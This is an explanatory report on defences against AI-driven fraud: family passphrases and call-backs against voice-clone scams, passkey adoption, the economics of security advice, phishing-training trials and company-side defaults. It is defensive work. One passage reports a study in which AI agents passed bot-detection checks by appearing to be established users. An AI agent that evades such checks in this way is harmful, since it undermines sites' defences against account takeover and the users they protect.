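The losses at each step compound. In a hypothetical example, 40% of families have a passphrase, 70% of those ask for it during the call, and 80% of those who ask don't give in when the caller can't supply it. The passphrase then stops 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 22%, of the scam calls.

| Invented case | Have a word | Ask for it | Hold firm | Calls stopped |
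|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 70% | 80% | 22% |
| Every family has a word | 100% | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| Families with a word always use it properly | 40% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Half as many families have a word | 20% | 70% | 80% | 11% |

The number of families saved from paying would be smaller, because many of these calls would have failed anyway. If 360 of every 1,000 families would otherwise have paid, in line with the 36% in Heiding and colleagues' study of scam calls, and the passphrase worked as often for them as for the other families, it would save about 81 of them. It might save fewer, since families that agree on a passphrase are probably warier to begin with.

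### What the official advice leaves out

The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) gives the passphrase one line: "Create a secret word or phrase with your family to verify their identity." It doesn't explain how to choose the word, when to ask for it or what to do if the caller can't supply it. The same list tells people to listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words, which is weak advice because listeners often mistake voice clones for the real person. A year later, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) repeated that advice while acknowledging that a cloned voice and the real one "can sound nearly identical".

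The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) recommends a password that is "easy to remember in a panic, hard to forget, and not public information", such as a family joke. People with poor memories can write it down, because a phone scammer is unlikely to break into the house to find it. The EFF says that asking for the password also helps by giving the listener a minute to think and perhaps to ring the relative back.

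Advice differs on when to ask for the family passphrase. WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, says relatives can ask for it if they think a voice may be fake. That is the wrong trigger because the people who most need the check don't suspect anything. The EFF advises asking when a caller makes an urgent request for money, which a listener can recognise however convincing the voice is.

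Even then, asking feels unnatural. Jennifer DeStefano, an American mother whom scammers fooled with a copy of her daughter's voice, told a Senate subcommittee that people almost never stop a loved one in despair to check who they are. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* quotes both her and Hany Farid, who worked on the voice-clone tests by Barrington and colleagues. Farid likes code words, provided people have the clarity of mind to ask for them. He and his wife quiz each other from time to time, because people forget a word they rarely use.

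Refusing to pay may be harder still. In a 2024 British survey for Starling Bank, 8% of people said they would send whatever a friend or relative asked for in such a call, even if it seemed strange. They expected to pay despite the kind of suspicion that is supposed to make people ask for a passphrase.

### When the word is forgotten or stolen

A granddaughter who really is calling from a police station may forget the passphrase. If her grandfather treats a wrong answer as proof of fraud, he won't help her. If he accepts an excuse such as "I can't think, I hit my head", he will accept it from a scammer too.

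In an invented example, 50 of 100 urgent calls are genuine, real relatives remember the passphrase four times in five, and one scammer in 50 has learned it. Then 41 callers give the right passphrase, and 40 of them are genuine. The other 59 fail, and ten of them are real relatives. So a right answer is strong evidence that the caller is genuine, but about one in six of the callers who fail is genuine too. If a caller doesn't know the passphrase, it is sensible to refuse payment for now and check another way, and WeLiveSecurity tells families to end the call and ring back.

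A passphrase can also leak. Families often agree on one in a group chat, where anyone who later breaks into a member's account can read it. The intruder who got into the shoe-shop customer's mailbox could have found a passphrase there as easily as a reset link. A language model would spot a message such as "let's use rhubarb if anyone ever rings in a panic", which a search for "password" might miss, judging by how well such models found secrets in the Enron emails. When an editor at Scientific American proposed a question and answer to her family, a relative immediately typed the answer into a group text, so they had to choose another.

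The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, recommends in *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* that people share a safe word in person or over an encrypted channel, and change it if anyone hints at it online. Sharing it in person is better because, although encryption protects a message in transit, the message then stays on every phone in the group, where a thief with an unlocked phone can read it. The Alliance also advises against using one word for several groups, since a leak at work would then expose the family.

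A scammer who hears a family's passphrase once can use it until the family changes it. A grandfather might give it away by trying to help the caller ("Is it rhubarb?"), which is why *Question EVERYTHING*, a campaign by the police and crime commissioner for Surrey, England, warns people never to prompt a caller. Someone could also overhear the word in a genuine emergency, if the granddaughter has to say it aloud on a crowded train. In either case, the family should replace it the same day.

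The hardest case is a scammer who calls two relatives at once. He calls the grandfather in the granddaughter's voice, and when the grandfather asks for the passphrase, the scammer calls the granddaughter in the grandfather's voice and asks her for it. She thinks she is being careful and tells him, and he repeats it to the grandfather. This kind of relay phishing takes two voice clones and good timing, so it is probably rare. A family can defeat it by agreeing that only the person who made the call ever says the passphrase. The scammer made both calls, so neither relative will tell him.

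### Memory questions and changing codes

A question about a shared memory needs no preparation, and the family can use a different one each time, but the answer may be public. The EFF and the University of Utah's *Virtual kidnapping scams on the rise* both suggest asking for a pet's name. WeLiveSecurity rules out pets and favourite teams because they appear on social media, and its advice is better now that AI agents can research a family so easily. The EFF's other example, asking when the two people on the call last saw each other, is stronger unless one of them posted photographs of the visit. The best questions are about details too dull to post, such as what the granddaughter spilled on the sofa.

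Changing codes solve the problem of a leaked passphrase, because a code that someone overhears is useless after about 30 seconds. Another Scientific American editor and his brother stored the same secret in their authenticator apps, so both phones show the same six digits. One brother asks the other for his number, hears the first three digits and reads out the last three, which shows that both have the secret. A scammer who guesses three digits has one chance in 1,000 of being right. *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026) describes a blogger's suggestion to extend the idea to whole families, because people forget a fixed word, strangers may overhear it and a trusted friend may give it away.

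But the grandfather has to find the app on his phone while somebody is crying at him, and a granddaughter whose phone has been stolen has no code. If the whole family shares one secret, a single lost phone exposes everybody. The half-and-half exchange also requires both people to read out digits, so a scammer with two phones can relay the halves between them if he is quick.

Phones could check callers' identities themselves. *CallShield* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two phones exchange proof of a shared secret during the call, hidden in the sound of the speech. Each pair of contacts sets up its own secret beforehand, so nobody has to remember anything, and every call uses a fresh challenge, so replaying a recording of an old call doesn't work. The check succeeded in 99.2% of tests on clean audio and over 95% with common kinds of distortion, and the system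 accepted no impostor who lacked the secret. However, it took an average of 63 seconds, which is a long time to wait when a relative seems to be in distress, and both people need the software. It also identifies the phone rather than the person, so a thief with a stolen phone might pass.

| Check | Preparation | If somebody overhears the answer | If a scammer relays answers between relatives | If the real relative is in trouble |
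|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word | Agree on it once | Useless until the family changes it | Holds only if the person who answers never says it | She may forget it |
| Memory question | None | The next question still works | Fails if the other relative answers | She may muddle the details |
| Changing code | An app on every phone | Expires in about 30 seconds | Fails if he is quick | She needs her phone |
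| Call back | A saved number | Nothing to overhear | Holds | She needs her phone, or somebody with her |

### Why a call back reaches the real person

Spoofing a number doesn't redirect calls made to it. When the grandfather dials his granddaughter's number, the network looks up which phone currently has it and rings that phone, even if a scammer has just spoofed the number.

It is safer to call back using the number saved in your contacts than the one in the call log, which may be new or differ from the real number by a digit. Scammers often explain a strange number by saying that they have lost their phone or changed their number. The FBI recommends confirming a new number through a channel that the two people have already used. On some landlines, a call can stay connected for a while after the person who answered hangs up if the caller stays on the line, so it is safer to ring back from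 a different phone.

A call back proves that the person who answers controls the relative's line. It relies on no secret that could leak, and it ends the conversation in which the scammer is applying pressure, so scammers work hard to prevent it. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes how a man told Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian, that a drug cartel had taken her 37-year-old daughter. He played a voice that sounded like the daughter in a panic and cut it off after a few words. He ordered Del Mastro not to speak and asked whether anybody was with her. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. She rang her daughter, who had been at work all day, only after the daughter failed to appear at the agreed grocery store.

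A passphrase might not have helped Del Mastro, because the "daughter" never stayed on the line long enough to answer a question. Del Mastro could have demanded that the man get the word from her daughter, which a real kidnapper could do, but messaging her daughter would have been easier. For people who are afraid to hang up on a kidnapping call, the University of Utah suggests repeating the demand slowly and claiming to write it down while trying to reach the supposed victim by phone, text or social media. Someone else in the room can make the call. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims* (2025), which concerns fake kidnappers who send doctored photographs, advises people always to try to contact the loved one before considering a ransom.

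Calling back also works for recorded messages. A man in Hong Kong lost about $1.2 million to scammers who sent him WhatsApp voice notes in what seemed to be his father's voice, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not blindly trust voice messages’*. He could have checked the messages by ringing his father on the usual number.

A video call is a less reliable test of who is calling than it used to be. The National Cybersecurity Alliance suggests switching to video because a scammer is less likely to have prepared fakes of both a face and a voice, but it says people should still ask for the passphrase. Arshad writes that in 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25.6 million after a video call on which everyone else was fake. He had suspected fraud until he saw what looked like his colleagues.

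### When nobody answers, or the wrong person does

If the granddaughter doesn't answer her phone, that doesn't show whether the caller's story is true. WeLiveSecurity warns that scammers may watch a family's social media and strike when the relative is abroad and unlikely to pick up. The grandfather can then ring somebody who may know where she is, such as her parents, her flatmate or her workplace. If three such people each have a 60% chance of answering, independently of one another, he has a 94% chance of reaching at least one. The caller's plea not to tell her parents is meant to prevent this, so it is another reason to ring them. He can also look up the number of the police station or hospital where she is supposed to be and ring it.

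If he still can't reach anybody, he should wait. If his granddaughter really is in jail, she would spend a few more hours there, whereas money sent abroad is often gone for good. Del Mastro doesn't expect to see hers again. A bank that delays a suspicious payment gives the family some time to check the story, even if the grandfather has already agreed to pay.

Only a thief who has taken over the granddaughter's number can answer the call back himself, perhaps in her voice. He must first get past her phone company, which takes much more work than faking a caller ID and makes little sense for scams on thousands of families. It is a real danger for a rich family or one with a determined enemy. The thief may also control messaging accounts tied to the number, so the family should try to reach someone who is physically with her. The grandfather shouldn't offer the passphrase on this call to prove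 who he is, since he would be giving it to the thief.

### Callers whom the word doesn't cover

Many of these scams add a second voice, such as a lawyer or police officer, because an official can explain where to send the money and why it is urgent. The grandfather shares no secret with a stranger, but the family can agree to require the passphrase for any request for money on the granddaughter's behalf. The caller then has to get it from her or wait while the grandfather reaches her, and a genuine lawyer can do either.

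A family passphrase doesn't help when a caller claims to be from a bank, because there is no relative to ask for it, but a call back does. In February 2026 the RCMP (2026), Canada's national police, described a resident of Nanaimo in British Columbia who lost about $24,000 (Canadian) to callers posing as Royal Bank of Canada staff. The calls and texts seemed to come from the bank's official number, and some of the texts contained security codes. The FBI advises people to hang up, look up the organisation's number independently and ring it. The number printed on the bank card is safer than one found in an online search, and in Britain people can dial 159 to reach their bank. Starling promises never to ask customers for their family's phrase, so a caller who claims to be from Starling and asks for one is a fraud.

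A bank can also give its customers the equivalent of a passphrase. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia's CallerCheck service lets a customer ask a caller to trigger a security message in the bank's app. Faking a phone number isn't enough to fake that message, but as with any passphrase, the check works only if the customer asks for it.

### How many families have a word

Four surveys give some idea of how common passphrases are. Banks or payment companies sponsored all of them.

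| Sponsor | Country and date | People surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | Australia, September 2025 | 1,988 | 20% had a safe word; 74% said they should |
| BNZ | New Zealand, September 2025 | 1,070 | 7% had set up safe words |
| Royal Bank of Canada | Canada, January 2026 | 1,540 | 27% had a family code word |
| Interac (payment network) | Canada, date not given | 1,500 | Most had none; 13% had never heard of the idea |

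CommBank's *How good are Australians at spotting an AI-powered deepfake scam?* (2026), the source of the Australian figures, suggests that persuading people is no longer the main difficulty. For every person with a safe word, almost three others agree they should have one. Two-thirds had not discussed AI scams with relatives or friends, so they could not have agreed on a word. Interac's *What’s the knowledge-action gap* found a similar pattern with other precautions, and 57% of Canadians named lack of time as an obstacle, although a passphrase takes only a minute to agree on.

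These figures are a poor basis for ranking the countries. BNZ's *AI Scam Fears Drive Shift In New Zealanders' Online Behaviour* describes people who set up a passphrase because they were worried about AI, which may leave out families who have had one for years. Even within Canada, using one question, RBC's *Fact or fiction?* (2026) found rates from 16% in Atlantic Canada to 35% in Quebec. All the figures are for people who say they have a passphrase, and it is unknown how many could recall it at two in the morning or have ever asked for it. Using the Canadian figure of 27% instead of 40% in the invented example would cut the share of calls stopped from 22% to about 15%.

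### Why there is no proof of fewer losses

The closest evidence comes from studies of other questions. The experiment that made cloned-voice calls to relatives and friends didn't test whether an agreed code word worked. In the test of the AI caller ViKing, warnings more than halved the share of volunteers who gave away secrets. This suggests preparation can change what people do on the phone, though the volunteers in that test weren't afraid for a relative.

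Starling Bank's *Safe Phrases* states that its customers had not reported AI voice cloning as a problem, so the bank couldn't have used its own records to show a fall in losses after it launched its campaign for "safe phrases" in 2024. The same page cites a survey in which 28% of British adults believed that such a scam had targeted them in the past year. Some of those people were probably mistaken, since they had no way to tell a cloned voice from an ordinary fraudster. Others may not have lost anything.

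Measuring losses would take a very large trial. Suppose one family in 1,000 lost money to a cloned-voice call each year and a passphrase halved that. Researchers would need to follow about 47,000 families with a passphrase and 47,000 without one for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A cheaper experiment would recruit a few hundred families who agree to receive a fake emergency call at an unannounced time, give half of them a passphrase, and count who asks for it and who gives in. The results would replace the calculation's two invented figures, for how often people ask and how often they hold firm, with measured ones.

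### The practice that holds up best

The call back should be the main check, because it needs no secret and works on fake bank staff as well as fake relatives. The passphrase is most useful when a call back can't work, for instance when the granddaughter really has lost her phone and is ringing from somebody else's. A family could agree on the following:

1. Any request for money, login codes or secrecy sets off the check, however genuine the voice sounds.
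2. The person who answered hangs up and rings the relative on the saved number. If there is no reply, he rings somebody close to her.
3. If she is on a borrowed phone, she gives the passphrase. Only the person who made the call says it, and nobody prompts her.
4. Without a call back or the passphrase, nobody pays until a second member of the family has helped to check. For a large sum, the family makes that second check even if the caller knows the word.
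5. The family chooses the word face to face, keeps it out of messages and changes it whenever anyone has said it on a call.
6. Twice a year somebody rings from an unfamiliar number and the family practises.

The granddaughter should also tell her grandfather in advance that she won't be hurt if he hangs up on her.

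## Why does individual effort not protect everyone?

A passkey protects only the people who use one, and a family passphrase helps only those who ask for it. How much crime these defences prevent across a country therefore depends on how many people use them and how well they work.

### How many people use passkeys

The most optimistic passkey figures come from the FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026). The Alliance, an industry group that writes the technical standards for passkeys and campaigns for their use, surveyed 11,000 adults in ten countries in April 2026. Two sets of login records give lower figures. One is the Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025), which pools data from large services. The other comes from Dashlane, a password-manager company, and covers the year to June 2026; Muncaster summarises it in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (2026).

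| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO Alliance, 2026 survey | People who had heard of passkeys | 90% |
| FIDO Alliance, 2026 survey | People with a passkey on at least one account | 75% |
| FIDO Alliance, 2026 survey | People who said they used passkeys whenever possible or most of the time | 49% |
| FIDO Alliance, 2025 index | Accounts with a passkey | 36% |
| FIDO Alliance, 2025 index | Logins made with a passkey | 26% |
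| Muncaster | Dashlane users' logins made with a passkey at Google | 28% |
| Muncaster | The same at PayPal, Amazon and eBay | 18%, 17% and 8% |

The survey and the login records can both be right. Somebody can use passkeys whenever possible and still type a password on most sites, because one in four major services, including Netflix and Spotify, didn't offer passkeys in June 2026, according to SC Media's *Website shames companies for not offering passkeys* (2026). But the survey is weaker evidence about the general public than the Alliance suggests. The Alliance's marketing chief, Shamas (2026), described the 49% as "nearly half the world's population", although the survey covered only people in ten countries who regularly log in to online services.

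Dashlane's customers probably care more than most people about secure logins, since they chose to install a password manager, but they still log in to Google without a passkey about 70% of the time. However, the share who store at least one passkey rose from 40% to 57% in a year.

Knowing about passkeys isn't enough to make people use them. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of security professionals by Yubico and Okta, which sell login products. In the survey, 87% knew about passkeys, but 43% still used a password to log in at work. Many of those using passwords may have had no choice, because employers usually decide how their staff log in.

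### What partial use achieves

Suppose that 1,000 people in a town would each lose an account this year without a defence that prevents 99% of takeovers. If 49% of the town uses it, and everyone is equally at risk, it saves about 485 of those accounts. Of the 515 people who still lose one, 510 never used the defence. Persuading another 10% of the town to use it would save 99 more accounts, while making it perfect would save only the five lost by people who already use it.

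The real benefit would probably be smaller. People who skip a second login step may also reuse passwords, and if they were already twice as likely to lose an account as the people who use the defence, the defence would prevent only 32% of the losses. Criminals who fail against protected accounts can also spend more time on the rest. The 99% is Microsoft's figure for ordinary MFA on organisations' accounts, and no comparable figure exists for passkeys at home.

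### When ignoring advice makes sense

A common explanation for low take-up is that people are lazy or badly informed. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that they are often right to ignore the advice. Everybody who follows a piece of advice spends time on it, but it helps only those who would otherwise have become victims. Following it is worthwhile only if

time it takes < reduction in the chance of harm × time or money a victim loses.

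Herley imagined an attack that hits 1% of people a year, with each victim spending ten hours dealing with it. Averaged over the whole population, that is six minutes per person a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow uses more of the public's time than the attack does, even if the advice works perfectly.

Cormac Herley's main real example of security advice that takes more time than it saves was checking web addresses for signs of a fake site. He estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and that each victim lost ten hours, an average of about two minutes per user. Checking addresses for a minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year. He valued that time, across the 180 million Americans then online, at $15.9 billion a year, against phishing losses of about $60 million. Banks absorbed most of those losses. American rules limit a customer's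 liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reports it within two days, and the bank can't raise that limit even if the customer was careless.

AI makes attacks cheaper, so the share of people who become victims may rise. That would not justify the advice to study web addresses. If each victim loses ten hours, spending a minute a day on this would save as much time as it takes only if phishing caught 61% of people every year, more than 160 times Herley's estimate. But a rise in victims would strengthen the case for measures that take little time. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, 17% of people said they knew that at least one of their accounts had been compromised in the past year. If each of them lost ten hours, the average loss across everyone surveyed would be about 17 seconds a day. Ten hours is probably too high for many of them, since some of the accounts may have been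 old ones that they hardly used.

Easier tools do more than the rise in attacks to make protecting yourself worth the time. A passkey checks the web address automatically. Biometric Update's *New benchmarking tool shows passkeys boost conversion success by 30%* (2025) reports that passkey logins took 8.5 seconds on average, against more than 30 for methods such as emailed or texted codes. If setting up a passkey takes two minutes, the user recovers that time after about six logins, even if nobody ever attacks the account. These figures come from companies that promote passkeys. Passwords filled in by the browser are also quick, so passkeys save time mainly for people who would otherwise wait for a code.

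Herley's judgement on reused passwords is out of date. He estimated that the typical person had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, so using a different password for each account would nearly quadruple the number to remember, for what he called a minor reduction in risk. Criminals now test billions of leaked passwords automatically, and a password manager can store a different one for each account.

The same reasoning weakens the case for every family agreeing on a passphrase. The FBI recorded just over $5 million in losses to AI-related distress scams in 2025, or about two cents for each of roughly 260 million American adults. At Herley's rate of $14.50 an hour, which was twice the minimum wage, a one-minute conversation costs each person 24 cents. Even if passphrases stopped every one of these scams, they would take more than 12 years to save that much per person. The true losses are surely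 higher than the recorded ones, and the calculation leaves out fear and shame. Still, it suggests that families with an older relative should be the first to agree on a passphrase, and that other households have more urgent things to do. Ringing a relative back takes time only when a suspicious call comes.

Herley still wanted people to follow some advice, but he wanted those who give it to find out how common each kind of harm is, put the most useful advice first, aim it at those most at risk and withdraw what no longer helps. Few of the long lists of advice that news sites published in late 2026 would meet these standards.

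### Whether training makes people safer

If most people won't study web addresses unprompted, their employers can make them practise. Many employers send staff fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. The hospital system had randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. Four saw different kinds of lesson after clicking, and the fifth saw only an error page. Everyone received one fake email a month for eight months in 2023.

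The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. The content of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about the holiday policy. Staff who had recently finished the hospital's compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had finished it long before.

The lessons may have failed partly because few people read them. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24%. People who finished an interactive lesson, with questions to answer, were 19% less likely to click on later emails. They may already have been more careful, but people who finished a plain page of advice showed no such gain, which counts against that explanation.

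Earlier trials had mixed results. Training usually helps in laboratory studies, where volunteers spend several minutes on the material. But Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month trial by Lain and others among 14,000 employees of a company, in which trained staff clicked more often than untrained staff. A smaller follow-up found that training helped slightly, but emails that only warned people about the consequences of clicking again worked just as well. Similarly, in the ViKing test, warning volunteers beforehand made them much more careful. A well-timed reminder may help more than a course, but households rarely get one just before a scam call.

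Repeated attacks also weaken the protection from a small improvement. In the hospital, 56% of staff clicked on at least one of the eight emails, though only about 10% clicked in a typical month. If each email independently fools 10% of people, eight emails fool 57% at least once. Training that cuts the rate to 8.3% lowers this only to 50%. Each message costs an attacker almost nothing, so they can send far more than eight.

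The trial measured clicks by hospital workers, and most households get no training, so its percentages are weak evidence about phone scams. According to HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, the researchers advised organisations to focus on two-factor login and password managers that work only on the correct site.

### Losses that fall on somebody else

Even a person who does Herley's calculation correctly can make a choice that harms others. The intruder in the shoe-shop customer's mailbox can write to her brother from her address, imitate the style of her old emails and ask for an urgent loan. If he sends the money, he loses it because of a password he didn't choose. Economists call a cost that one person's choice imposes on others an externality.

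Suppose a precaution takes $2 worth of a user's time and lowers the chance that her account is taken over this year by one percentage point. If a takeover would cost her $100 and her friends $200 in total, the precaution is worth $1 to her and $3 to the group. It makes sense for her to skip it, even though the group would be $1 better off if she took it.

Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), argued that systems tend to fail when the people who guard them don't suffer the losses. For example, American banks had to refund a disputed cash machine withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually insist that their machines were secure and the customer was mistaken or lying. The British banks spent more on security but still suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore argued that the British banks' staff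 grew careless because they had little reason to take complaints seriously.

An email provider today is in much the same position as those British banks. When an intruder reads a customer's mail and resets her shopping passwords, the customer and the shops lose money, but the provider loses almost nothing. Stricter logins do cost the provider money. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, 47% of people said they were likely to give up on a purchase or login if they forgot their password, and a company that adds login steps risks losing customers in the same way. Herley calculated that if one in ten of the 48 million customers of the American bank Wells Fargo needed a member of staff to reset a password, at $10 each, the bank would pay $48 million. He estimated that this was most of what phishing cost the whole country in a year.

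Customers mostly can't see which companies are careful, so they can't push the others to do better. A shop that stores its passwords safely looks the same as one that doesn't, so customers choose on price, and the careful shop has paid for something that wins it no business. Anderson and Moore compare this to economist George Akerlof's used-car market, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad won't pay extra for a good one. Scott Helme, a security researcher, made a website that lists major services without passkeys, but nobody can make a similar list for password storage by looking at login pages.

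The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), showed that the result depends on how people's efforts combine.

- Sometimes safety depends on the sum of everyone's effort. A phone scam stops paying once enough people refuse to fall for it, so each person is tempted to leave the caution to others.
- In other cases the least careful person decides the outcome. One relative who keeps the family passphrase in an unprotected mailbox can give it away for everyone, however careful the others are.
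- Occasionally one person's effort is enough. A bank clerk who questions a transfer can save the family's money after all the relatives have been fooled.

A unique password protects its owner from credential stuffing even if every other customer uses the same weak password. It also protects her friends, because attackers can't use that route to write to them in her name, so it is one of the few pieces of advice that people should follow both for their own sake and for the sake of others.

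### People who cannot follow the advice

Most login advice assumes that each person controls their own phone. When a household shares a phone, texted codes and passkeys work for anyone who is holding it and knows the PIN. A code sent to the family phone helps keep strangers out of a woman's account, but a husband who reads her messages can use it to get in. Employers have a similar problem with shared computers. In the FIDO Alliance's survey of organisations, 39% of those that reported technical barriers to passkeys named shared devices as one of them.

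Some people need help to log in. Suppose a man with early dementia can no longer manage his bank's app, so his daughter logs in from her own phone with his password. The bank sees an unfamiliar device in another town, as it would if a thief logged in, and its fraud checks may lock both of them out. Some banks let a customer name a helper, who gets a separate login, sometimes with view-only access. This is safer than sharing a password because the bank can tell the two people apart.

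Stricter login rules would lock out more legitimate users. In Google's experiment with extra login checks, just under 3% of users failed to get in within a short time. On a service with 100 million users, that could mean up to three million people. Some would have got in later or had only lost interest, but others would have been locked out of the mailbox they needed to recover their other accounts.

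A few workarounds help. A physical security key can stay on its owner's keyring even if the family shares the phone. Herley pointed out that passwords written down and kept somewhere safe are exposed only to people who can reach that place, so a notebook at home is a reasonable choice for someone who can't use a password manager, unless they live with the person they fear. A family passphrase doesn't help someone who has no family to share it with, and an older person living alone may have no one to ring for a second opinion. The FIDO Alliance's online survey of people who regularly log in probably missed many people in this position, so its 90% awareness figure is weak evidence about them.

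### Who should carry the burden

Some argue that the organisations best able to defend against cyberattacks should take on more of the work. The Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) proposed moving responsibility away from individuals, small businesses and local governments, and making software companies liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions. American policy has since become less demanding in some respects. In June 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that dropped a plan to require federal agencies' software suppliers to send the government proof that they had developed their software securely.

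There is a strong economic case for shifting security work from individuals to companies. At Herley's rate, one minute from each of 180 million people is worth about $43 million, while a company can fix a login page once for all its customers. Defaults also seem to achieve more than persuasion. Microsoft made passkeys the standard login for new accounts in May 2025, and passwordless logins then rose by 120%, according to SC Media's *Passkey use doubles year over year; Google, Amazon lead in authentications*. Dashlane concluded that such defaults do more than any amount of education. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells tools for storing passkeys, but defaults do reach people who never read security advice.

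Others argue that people must stay responsible for their own safety. Customers who always get their money back have less reason to check a caller's story, and careful customers pay for careless ones through higher charges. Protection can also reduce people's freedom and privacy. A bank that can block a suspicious payment can also block one that its customer really wants to make. A phone company has to analyse private calls to test voices for signs of cloning, and a service that looks for unusual logins has to record where its customers are and which devices they use.

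Companies can also grow careless when someone else bears the loss, as the British cash machines showed. A sensible rule is therefore to put the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, which depends on the attack. Only the service can spot password spraying, so it is the obvious party to bear those losses. Losses from a reused password are harder to assign, because only the customer knows that she reused it, but the service chose to rely on a password.

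The case for personal responsibility is strongest when a scammer phones a grandfather and poses as his granddaughter, because he can call the real granddaughter to check in a minute, and no one else who could stop the scam hears the conversation. But this assumes he is calm enough to call her, and the scammer has spent the whole conversation trying to panic him.

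## What can companies stop before it reaches a person?

By the time the grandfather has to decide whether to believe his caller, a voice-cloning firm may have supplied the software, and phone companies have carried the call showing a false number. If he believes the caller, his bank will be asked to move the money. In the shoe-shop case, the email provider let the intruder in. Each of these companies has a chance to stop the crime without relying on the victim's judgement.

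### Safer settings by default

In 2021 Google began turning on two-step login for people who hadn't asked for it. Kim (2022), a director of account security at Google, reported in *Making you safer with 2SV* that the company had enrolled over 150 million people this way and had made the second step compulsory for more than two million YouTube creators. Kim said that hijackings among these users had fallen by 50%. Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* pointed out that Google didn't disclose how many accounts that was. The change would have saved 75,000 accounts if one in 1,000 of the 150 million people would otherwise have lost one, and 750,000 if one in 100 would have.

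The 50% drop is far smaller than the 99% that Microsoft measured for accounts with MFA. This is probably partly because Google's users already had some protection before the change, since Google challenged suspicious logins on every account. The remaining hijackings may also have involved relay phishing or stolen session tokens, which most second steps don't stop. Kim mentions no comparison group, so part of the drop may have had other causes.

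Microsoft announced in *Pushing passkeys forward* (2025) that people opening a new personal account no longer need to create a password. They log in another way, and Microsoft then prompts them to set up a passkey. Credential stuffing, which tries leaked passwords on other accounts, can't work on an account that has no password.

People who already had a Microsoft account keep their password until they delete it. Microsoft now suggests their best available sign-in method before the password, and this cut password use by over 20% in its experiments. But an attacker can ignore the suggestion and choose the password. The new default therefore helps people with old accounts least, and they are also the most likely to have an old, reused password.

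Safer logins can also be good business. Microsoft reported that people using passkeys got into their accounts about 98% of the time, against 32% for people using passwords. Microsoft doesn't say whether the 32% includes failed guesses by attackers. If it does, the gap is probably exaggerated, since the same announcement counted 7,000 password attacks a second. Still, a customer who gets in at the first attempt doesn't need support staff to help them log in or give up on a purchase because they can't.

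A year later, Microsoft's *World Passkey Day* (2026) reported that hundreds of millions of consumers log in with a passkey every day. Phishing-resistant login covers 99.6% of Microsoft's own users and devices, where the company can abolish weaker methods. Microsoft is also tightening account recovery for organisations that use its login system. It now sells them a process that checks a government identity document against the person's face, and from January 2027 it will stop letting people reset their work passwords by answering security questions. Both changes apply to work accounts, so they wouldn't help the shoe-shop customer with her private mailbox.

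### Telling a customer from a criminal

Services that reject leaked passwords when a customer chooses one can repeat the check at each login, when the customer types the password, and so catch a password that leaked years after it was chosen. They can also ask for more proof when a login doesn't fit the customer's habits, as Google does. Most customers rarely see these requests, which therefore annoy them less than a second step at every login.

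Bot detection tries to tell people from programs, which matters because credential stuffing and password spraying depend on enormous numbers of attempts. Older checks set a puzzle, such as picking out the photographs that contain a bus. Newer ones usually show the visitor nothing and use background signs to score how likely he is to be an ordinary user. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) looked for four major bot-detection products on the front pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found at least one on roughly 10% of them. The real share must be higher, because sites often put these checks only on their login and payment pages. Two-thirds of the sites they found used a product that works by scoring alone.

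The researchers then built test pages protected by the four products and tried to get through with seven paid services and eight AI agents. The paid services passed the puzzle checks every time, but succeeded only 23% of the time on average against the most common scoring product. Some AI agents also failed at first, but passed once they appeared to be an established user. That appearance worked for different agents and against different products. Once an agent had it, the scoring check added no measurable cost to each attempt.

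These pages had none of the other defences a bank would use, such as limits on wrong guesses and records of each customer's usual devices. The experiment therefore shows that bot detection is a poor barrier by itself, but it doesn't show that AI agents can break into bank accounts. Criminals also seem to consider bot detection a poor barrier. Ousat and colleagues cite an analysis of 22 credential-stuffing groups in which 85% of the targeted organisations already had bot detection.

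Companies can't easily fix this by making the checks stricter. The checks have to rely on signs that millions of ordinary people give off without effort, so criminals can acquire them too. Stricter checks would probably also turn away genuine customers who have just bought a new phone or who block tracking in their browser.

### Checking the number on the screen

American phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to show whether a caller has a right to the number on the screen. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates these companies, describes how the system works and proposes to tighten it in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026).

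1. The company that puts the call onto the network attaches a digitally signed record containing the caller's number and a rating.
2. An A means that the company knows its customer and knows that the customer may use that number. A B means that it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number. A C means that it can vouch for neither, often because the call came from another network.
3. The company that delivers the call checks the signature, which shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since.
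4. That company can use the result to help decide whether to block the call, label it or let it through.

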